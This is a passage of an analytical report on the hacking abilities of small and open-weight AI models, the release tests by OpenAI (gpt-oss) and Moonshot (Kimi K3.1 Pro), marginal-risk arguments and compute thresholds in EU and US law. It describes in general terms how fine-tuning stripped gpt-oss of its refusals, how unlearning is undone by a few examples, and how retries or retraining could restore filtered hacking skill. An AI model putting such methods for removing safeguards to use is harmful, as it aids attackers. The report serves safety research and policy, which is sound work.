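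This calculation assumes that small models improve as fast as frontier models and gain as much from long runs, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that no step is impossible for the model. If one were, the attacker would have to wait for a better model.

The same reasoning gives possible dates for a home computer. Mythos 5 appeared in June 2026, so if small models lag by 6 to 12 months, one that runs on a gaming graphics card would match its hacking ability between December 2026 and June 2027. That is probably too early, because open models seem to lag more on hacking (6 to 7 months, in Epoch AI's estimate) than on general ability (4 months). Lengthening the small models' lag in the same proportion gives roughly 10 to 20 months, or April 2027 to February 2028. These dates only illustrate the argument, since nobody has measured how far small models lag on hacking.

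### How steady is the lag?

Open models can fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months stays constant. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind the frontier can do tasks half as long as the frontier model can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a model five and a half months behind can do tasks only 44% as long. Those lags are the midpoints of AISI's estimates for 2025 and July 2026, so open models may have moved closer to the frontier in time while falling slightly further behind in ability. The faster rate also means that models reach seemingly remote levels of ability sooner.

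Part of the lag may depend on distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The article suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying its models' answers would collect few examples of that skill. If so, filters on closed models would slow the spread of hacking skills as well as stop direct misuse.

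Kimi K3.1 Pro's results weaken this explanation, at least for network attacks. It matched Mythos 5 on the new ranges three months after Kimi K3 had been far behind the frontier. Moonshot had trained it with much more reinforcement learning, which does not require another company's answers about hacking. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AISI's suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer who copied only those general abilities could still end up with a model that is good at hacking. Exploit writing may be harder to pick up this way, but no one has published ExploitBench results for K3.1 Pro that would test this.

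US export controls on the most advanced chips could lengthen the lag, because the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. So far, open models have kept up despite using much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a tenth of its speculative figure for GPT-5. K2.5 came out five months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on the general index. The controls' effectiveness is disputed, as Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips.

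Small models need far less computation to train, as TU Wien's 13-hour run showed, so chip controls would slow them less directly. But both the TU Wien model and Qwen3-Coder-Next learned partly from larger models. If the large open models stopped improving, small ones would have fewer strong models to learn from, although those already published would remain available.

The lag is measured on simulated networks where nobody responds to attacks, so an open model that matches Mythos 5 there might not match it against active defenders. The Last Ones has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route for the attacker to find. The two Doing Life ranges add security software or other protections, but they still have a planted route and nobody responds to the attack. On a real network, a defender who noticed one of Kimi K3.1 Pro's seven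 failed runs on Doing Life could have prevented the three successful ones.

Zero Energy better shows what open models still cannot do, because neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 got through it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every completed run, according to Faisal. Open models have therefore not yet caught up to that level. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027, which assumes that the past year's lag will hold for a larger jump in ability.

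Attackers also need time after a model's release before they can use its abilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between releases from the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute, and distinguishes both from actual attacks. The delay depends partly on expertise. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, an assisted system that experts had spent months designing found all nine of its target flaws, while an autonomous one found none. An unskilled attacker with the same open model might have to wait until someone else published a working system.

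Public records show some effects of better models but not yet faster attacks. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared claims about AI and software flaws with a decade of records. It found that open-weight models had followed closed ones within months in finding and confirming flaws without human help, and that the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack had not changed noticeably. The review appeared in November, the month Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, so its records can show little about that model's effects.

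## Release tests for gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can't take back a model's weights once they publish them. Two companies have described how they prepared for this. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained one of them to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, to see how far an attacker could get. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the model's training and measured the effect.

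### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and their OpenAI colleagues (2025) object that a determined attacker will not use the model as released. They therefore simulated an attack themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, compared with less than $36 in the Princeton study. This attacker could train an existing model much further but could not build an equally good one from scratch.

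They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. It almost stopped refusing, and its general ability did not suffer. They then trained it separately for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it practised on sets of written questions and learned to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, it worked on 264 capture-the-flag tasks at a command line.

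Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, which is not a small model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it needs a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes, so it counts as a small open model, but they left it out because it is less capable. The larger model's results are probably an upper limit for the smaller one, though the smaller model may come close in software work. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% and gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7%. The gap was wider on hard science questions, where they scored 80.1% and 71.5%.

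### Results in the two fields

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields. High is the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after this training, it would be below High too.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Most of the improvement came from browsing and from no longer refusing.

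The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level puzzles slightly, by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any test. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. gpt-oss failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on approaches that were working, problems that have little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised by the small gain, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent.

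The Princeton team's much larger gain was on high-school puzzles with an older model, and came mostly from retrying. Wallace and colleagues also looked at retries, and estimated by extending a curve fitted to their results that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

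OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, and the company released both models. The study says its results contributed to that decision. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) say the results led them to believe the release would do limited new harm.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method in advance and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table shows eight. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't see how close either model was to the threshold for High.

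### Feedback from software and from biology

The model received different kinds of feedback in the two halves of OpenAI's experiment. At the command line, it got the real result of each action. In the biology training, it answered questions and read web pages. A grader can check these answers against a key, but nothing in that process shows whether a procedure would work in a laboratory.

A physical experiment needs materials, equipment and skilled people. It may run for days or weeks, and it can fail without anything like an error message to show why. If getting a result takes 367 tries, ten-second software tests would take about an hour in total, while week-long experiments run one after another would take about seven years. Running the experiments side by side would save time, but each would still need its own materials and labour.

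More computation did not make up for this missing feedback. Wallace and colleagues asked the model the same biology questions many times and took its most common answer, but the scores did not improve. Brown and colleagues had found a similar result with mathematics problems that had no automatic checker.

The argument that retries could push a small model past a dangerous threshold is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology. The knowledge in a model could still make it dangerous in biology, but small size limits that knowledge, as the gap between the two gpt-oss models on science questions suggests. Automated laboratories could speed up feedback from experiments, but for now slow feedback limits both testers and attackers. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless substitutes for the abilities of concern, and a written test score is only indirect evidence of what a person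 could do with the model's help.

### What Moonshot removed

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot was concerned about hacking because its model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding material.

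It then gave models up to three attempts to turn recently disclosed flaws in widely used software into working exploits. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the scores with and without the filtering. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |
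| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But it reversed only a sixth of the unfiltered version's 57-point improvement over Kimi K3.

Even this effect may be partly chance. The four percentages match a test of 21 tasks on which the models solved 19, 18, 17 and 7. Moonshot has not published the test, and one with 42 or 63 tasks could give the same percentages. But if there were only 21 tasks, the filtering changed the score by just two tasks, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

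Retries could also make up the difference. If all the tasks were equally hard, the released model would solve 94% of them in five attempts, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. In practice, the gains from retries usually shrink faster than this estimate assumes, but an attacker could make more than five attempts.

Outside tests can measure how much skill remains after the filtering, but not how much it removed, because nobody outside Moonshot has the unfiltered version. AISI found the released model roughly level with Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. It published that result in December, about a month after Moonshot released the weights and too late to affect the release.

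### Could later training restore the skill?

A safeguard in an open-weight model has to survive whatever training other people give it. OpenAI's experiment showed that refusals don't. Methods that try to make a finished model forget something ("unlearning") are also fragile. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated these methods.

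Leaving material out of the training data from the start works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best methods applied to finished models. A few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little, so according to the paper, the main obstacle would probably be getting good practice data, which might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need experts to prepare. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge while a model learned everything else. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much additional medical text as a model that had only been filtered to match an unfiltered model's grasp of medical text.

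Filtering may work less well against hacking. Medical knowledge consists largely of facts that a model must have read somewhere, whereas writing an exploit also takes programming, debugging and persistence, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Practice data for hacking is also easier to get, because a program can generate security exercises, as the TU Wien team's did. Tse and colleagues point out that filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a search tool supplies.

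The gpt-oss results are inconclusive. Extra security training barely improved the model, but OpenAI had concentrated its filtering on biology, so there may have been little security knowledge to restore. The filtering roughly halved the amount of some biology material but had no clear effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

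No one seems to have published an attempt to restore what Moonshot removed. The model's size is probably its best protection, since few people have the hardware to retrain it. But anyone who succeeded could share the retrained model, and a small model filtered in the same way wouldn't be protected by its size.

### Marginal risk

Both companies justified their releases partly by comparing their models with what already existed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains this reasoning in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond that from closed models and existing technology, such as web search. A model that repeats dangerous information anyone can find in an encyclopedia has low marginal risk.

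Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names a specific threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk open models add, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a good deal from fake sexual images of real people, which existing models already made easy to produce. They made the judgement about software flaws in February 2024, assuming that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

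How much the release of K3.1 Pro helps attackers depends on what they could already use. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those closed models come with filters and monitoring. If these safeguards stop most attackers, an open model slightly behind the frontier still gives those attackers something new. The open model adds less if the safeguards fail, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model's safeguards work.

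Moonshot's case is stronger when K3.1 Pro is compared with other open models. On Moonshot's own test, the released version scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, while the unfiltered version would have been almost 5 points ahead. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models and concluded that it might add slightly to the biological abilities available but would not advance them much. That comparison made gpt-oss look riskier relative to the other models, because the researchers had not retrained them in the same way.

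Test scores can miss part of the risk a release adds. Suppose a new model that runs on a laptop scores the same as an existing one that needs a rack of servers. Judged by scores alone, its marginal risk looks like zero, but many more people can now use that ability in private. For small open models, this wider access may matter more than any difference in score.

### How small additions accumulate

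Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, the best open model scores 40, and every developer is willing to publish a model that adds no more than 5 points to the best open score. Five releases that add 4 points each bring that score to 60. All five pass the test because each release raises the baseline for the next.

Wallace and colleagues give this warning about their own method and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different limit. In the example, comparing every release with the original score of 40 would have stopped the second one, which scored 48.

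However, it is hard for one company to keep to a fixed baseline. If a rival has already published a model that scores 48, withholding another at the same level protects nobody and loses the company customers. Each developer can be right that its own model adds little risk, even as the total risk keeps rising. Only a limit that binds all developers would prevent this, and comparing each new model with those already released doesn't set such a limit.

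### The arguments for and against open release

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models let users decide for themselves what a model may do, whereas the developer of a closed model makes that decision alone. Researchers can also study an open model's internal workings, and open models help prevent a few companies from controlling the market. Moonshot argues that open weights also improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that seldom get attention.

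Those who favour restriction reply that the same release helps attackers, and that nobody can undo it. Tse and colleagues write that most people couldn't remove a large model's safeguards themselves, but one skilled team can do it and publish the altered version for everyone else. Corrections spread less reliably, since users of an open model have to choose to install them. For these reasons, Tse and colleagues think an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

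They also recommend intermediate steps. Z.ai, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released GLM-5.3 first to selected security organisations for testing, then to other users through its own servers, and finally as public weights. Releasing in stages gives defenders a head start and leaves time to cancel the release of the weights, but once the weights are public, the risk is the same as if the company had published them at the start.

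The dispute is partly about how much harm capable open models do, and the evidence on that is recent. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had by then reached a similar level, and little had visibly changed in the month after its weights came out. "Black October" followed, with a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws and more reports of hacking.

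At the end of that month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability, and expected the software industry to face an expensive change in how it works. Lambert still thought some warnings about Mythos were exaggerated, partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3, for example, an attacker would still have needed to get people to visit a malicious website.

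Black October doesn't clearly support either side. A disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw before an attacker used it, which is what supporters of openness hope for. But attackers can use the disclosure to find the flaw in copies of the software that haven't been updated. Lambert's original argument also had a weakness, because a month without visible harm is a short trial, especially if attackers need time to build working systems around a new model.

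### How long a release test stays valid

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI measured what its own researchers could get out of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that others might get more out of it with better agent software, a wider range of practice tasks or further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Better software has since improved the results of the smaller gpt-oss model. AISLE's scanner, built months after the release, helped it find the FreeBSD flaw. Finding that flaw is far short of OpenAI's High threshold, but the original test could not have measured what the model could do with the scanner.

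The test also excluded anyone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed an attacker would have, as METR notes. A biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and then publish the result, unintentionally giving others a more dangerous starting point.

A release test therefore can't establish an upper limit on what later methods will achieve, so it is sensible to leave a margin between the highest score in testing and the level considered dangerous. It is hard to say how wide the margin should be, because additional effort helped the Princeton team's model a good deal on easy puzzles but barely helped OpenAI's on hard ones. Released weights can't be recalled, but testing the model again as new software appears could warn defenders that the margin is shrinking.

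A release test only has to cover the period until a better model appears, because attackers will usually switch to it. By late 2026, an attacker with the hardware for both would have had little reason to choose gpt-oss-120b over Kimi K3.1 Pro. For a small model, the relevant replacement is the next one that fits on a home computer. These replacements don't reduce the total risk, since the newer model is more capable. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. They called for models that resist harmful retraining and for stronger defences in society.

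## Legal and company thresholds applied to small models

A developer has to run tests as thorough as OpenAI's only if a law or its own policy requires them. Legislators have mostly used compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model, while companies have mostly used capability thresholds. Small open models fall below the main compute thresholds, often by a wide margin, and no public test has shown one reaching a company's threshold for hacking.

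### What the laws cover

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can also argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. Open-source models are exempt from some ordinary paperwork but not from the duties on systemic risk.

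The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It therefore covers Alibaba's Qwen models. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to simplify or delay some requirements, changes that the law firm Paul, Weiss describes as targeted.

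California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models" that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Developers of such models must publish basic information about them and report serious safety incidents, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. A California State Assembly analysis lists the revenue test, which gave smaller developers fewer duties, among a late round of changes to the bill.

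New York's law uses the same two figures. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In November, the state opened registration for large developers and announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

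| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| EU, modified models | One third of the original model's training compute | A provider's duties, usually limited to the modification | Non-binding guideline |
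| California | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports, plus a safety framework for large companies | In force |
| New York | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). However, GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years.

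### A worked example

For ordinary dense models, the Commission's guidelines estimate training compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes it and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the model.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model in the Princeton study, has about 32.5 billion parameters. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens and the coding versions on another 5.5 trillion, for a total of 23.5 trillion. The estimate is therefore

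6 × (32.5 × 10^9) × (23.5 × 10^12) ≈ 4.6 × 10^24 operations.

That is 46% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than 5% of the thresholds in California and New York. The next table compares it with other open-weight models. The figure for gpt-oss-120b uses the Commission's other method, which multiplies the chips' running time by their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, and the share is assumed to be half, as in the Commission's own examples. The figure for Kimi K2.5 is Epoch AI's estimate.

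| Model | Size | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU systemic-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Small | 8.6 × 10^23 | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Needs a data-centre chip | 3.7 × 10^24 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Small | 4.6 × 10^24 | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion parameters | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% |

The EU threshold also misses some larger models, such as Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. OpenAI attacked its own gpt-oss-120b in one of the most thorough release tests any developer has published, but none of these compute thresholds would have required it to test that model.

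A small dense model could cross the EU threshold fairly soon. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would have crossed it with 51 trillion training tokens, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion for its next generation, Qwen3. Mixture-of-experts models are much further from the threshold, because only their active parameters count towards the estimate. Qwen4-35B-A3B, with about 3.8 billion active parameters, would need roughly 440 trillion tokens. Two models that use similar amounts of memory on a home computer can therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold, and the one above it isn't necessarily more dangerous.

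### Modifying a model

Someone who modifies another company's model might create a danger that the original test missed. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat that person as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, that threshold is about 1.5 × 10^24 operations.

The Princeton team's 8 GPU-hours come nowhere near that. Even at an H100's top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, they amount to

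8 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 operations,

which is less than a fifty-thousandth of the trigger. At half that speed, it would take about 860,000 GPU-hours to reach the trigger, and these would cost nearly $4 million at the price the team paid.

The TU Wien model is a better test of the rule because training more than doubled its success rate at taking control of a machine. The final training run used four data-centre chips for about 13 hours. If they were H100s running at top speed, that is at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations. To count under the rule, the modification would have needed some 1,500 times as many, because a third of Qwen3 4B's original training is about 2.9 × 10^23 operations.

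If whoever modifies a model cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines use a fixed figure instead. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, that figure is a third of 10^23. Both experiments used less than a hundredth of that too.

The European Commission chose the one-third rule partly so that people adapting small models would not face a stricter test than those adapting large ones. Training a small model on the same data takes less compute, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would apply to large models first. The Commission also says it set the threshold high to spare most developers from these duties. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and expects more to meet it as the compute spent on modifications grows.

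That reasoning assumes that a model's abilities change roughly in proportion to the compute used to modify it. The assumption may hold for general ability, but it fails for the TU Wien model, which improved greatly at one skill with about $121 of rented chips. Even if the training had been large enough to trigger the rule, the new provider's duties would have concerned documentation, copyright and training data. The provider would have had to test for dangerous abilities only if the original or modified model counted as a systemic risk.

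Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which operations count as training. For models below the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission counts only operations that directly contribute to changing the parameters. It is unclear whether this includes the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which can take much of the computation. When deciding whether a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission counts more, including the generation of private training examples that the developer later discards. But it excludes the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learned, so a small model can have a low total even if much of its ability came from a large one.

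SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That is more than six times the compute used to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifications. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the full 10^26 operations, so a person who downloads a very large open-weight model and retrains it with little compute probably falls outside the definition.

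### Compute at the time of use

None of these totals includes compute spent while someone is using the model, so an agent that retries a task many times doesn't add to its model's total. The AI Act's explanatory text refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", and SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications.

Counting the compute from use as well would not close this gap, because use adds too little. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 50-million-token run with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B uses about 3.3 × 10^18 operations. It would take 1.4 million such runs to equal the model's original training. Retries can therefore make a large difference to a task while using very little compute relative to the legal thresholds. A regulator also has no practical way to measure what people run at home.

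### Models below the thresholds

European and Californian officials foresaw that a model below their thresholds might still be dangerous. The European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. However, the model's capabilities or impact must match those of the most advanced models. A small model that has reached a fixed level of danger but is a year behind the frontier might not qualify. As the frontier advances, a given level of ability becomes harder to designate even though it is no less dangerous.

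SB 53 has a similar limitation because it defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a frontier model. It encourages developers to report serious incidents with other models but doesn't require them to. Its preamble states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. The reviews are meant to keep the definitions focused on frontier models, so the department is more likely to raise the threshold than lower it. A higher threshold would suit a law about frontier companies, but it would be even further above small models.

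### Company thresholds for hacking

A capability threshold avoids these problems in principle because it depends on what a model can do, not on how it was trained. If a 4-billion-parameter model could automate attacks on well-protected targets, OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels, High and Critical, would apply to it just as they would to a large model.

In December 2025, OpenAI was preparing as if each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI attributed part of the increase in capability to models working on their own for longer, which suggests that feedback and persistence already mattered to its thresholds. Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) notes that later models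 reached High. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, then decided in September 2026 that the model had reached that level, as its *Path to Astra* explains.

Other companies have treated hacking ability differently. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, and another for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the first level but had passed an "alert threshold" set below it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking in 2025. It listed advanced cyber operations as an ability the company would keep investigating, which left more to judgement. The following year, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview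 because of its hacking ability, without waiting for an agreed international standard.

These levels can be interpreted in many ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also warns that AI could greatly help human attackers before it automates anything, so a threshold based on automation might be reached too late. The post expresses fairly little concern about misuse overall, at least for models that a company hosts and can withdraw, but that reassurance doesn't apply to open-weight models.

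### Has a small open model reached one?

No public result puts a small open model at any of these levels. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b was below its High threshold even after hostile retraining, and gpt-oss-20b is less capable. The TU Wien model has one skill, which it uses on known mistakes in simulated machines. AISLE and others got small models to find a flaw in FreeBSD, but the models needed a lot of help, raised many false alarms, and did not exploit the flaw.

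This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because few people have run the relevant tests. Small open models have no public scores on cyber ranges, the tests closest to the whole operations that OpenAI's High level describes. The results above also don't cover a year or more of newer models. Nobody has shown that a small open model reaches that level, and the ones tested so far probably don't, because such models struggle with unfamiliar or multi-stage attacks.

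Under all three companies' 2025 policies, testers were to consider what an attacker could add to a model, such as tools and better agent software. None of the policies set a standard budget of attempts or tokens, so two careful testers could follow the same policy and reach different answers. The AISI study showed that the budget alone can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

These policies also bind only the companies that wrote them. OpenAI's policy covers gpt-oss, and Google DeepMind can apply its own to its open Gemma models, but neither policy binds Alibaba or someone who retrains a Gemma model at home. SB 53 legally requires large companies to follow their own frameworks, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This requirement wouldn't apply if OpenAI released a small open model without testing it.

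### Is training compute a good filter?

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for deciding which models to examine more closely, because it correlates with ability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. They call it an imperfect proxy for risk and say that crossing a threshold should trigger notification and testing, with the test results determining which safeguards a model needs. The EU uses a similar procedure.

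An advantage of compute thresholds is that they can be applied early. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests on the existing model. A compute threshold would have identified Astra as a model to watch before its training began, though it could not have predicted the test results.

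*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute thresholds, as governments now use them, are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Small models increasingly outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier. Developers can also improve a model in many ways without more training, such as by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer.

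Recent small models are evidence for Hooker's view. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released ten months after OpenAI's o3, scored close to it on Epoch AI's general index. The Qwen model has 3 billion active parameters, so training it on even 100 trillion tokens would have taken 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. But this compares models from different dates, and at any one time the most capable models have usually been among those with the most training compute. The evidence is therefore stronger against using compute as a fixed measure of danger than against using it to identify the current frontier models, which is the use that Heim and Koessler defend.

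Ord (2025) warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a threshold based on training compute could lose much of its value if developers get more of a model's ability from compute at the time of use. Ord distinguishes this from compute that developers use to run a model in order to train another model or improve the same one. The Commission's systemic-risk total excludes compute at the time of use but includes at least some of the compute used for training or improving models, because it counts the generation of private training data.

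Ord also concludes that if a model needs a huge amount of compute to do something dangerous, publishing its weights gives little to people who can't afford to run it. This applies reasonably well to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs a rack of expensive hardware, but less well to small models, because extra attempts with them cost little more than electricity. For small models, the obstacle is more often a step they can't do at all.

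Later work has mostly looked for better triggers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, up from only a few when it was introduced. They found that a threshold defined relative to the largest training run would cover a much steadier number of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of individual models, with triggers such as their spending on AI research. SB 53's revenue test partly takes this approach.

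A relative threshold and a rule based on spending would both make the frontier easier to regulate, but they would do less about small models. A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow, which leaves small models further below it. A spending rule could cover a large company's small models, but not those of someone working at home or those from a university group, such as the TU Wien model.

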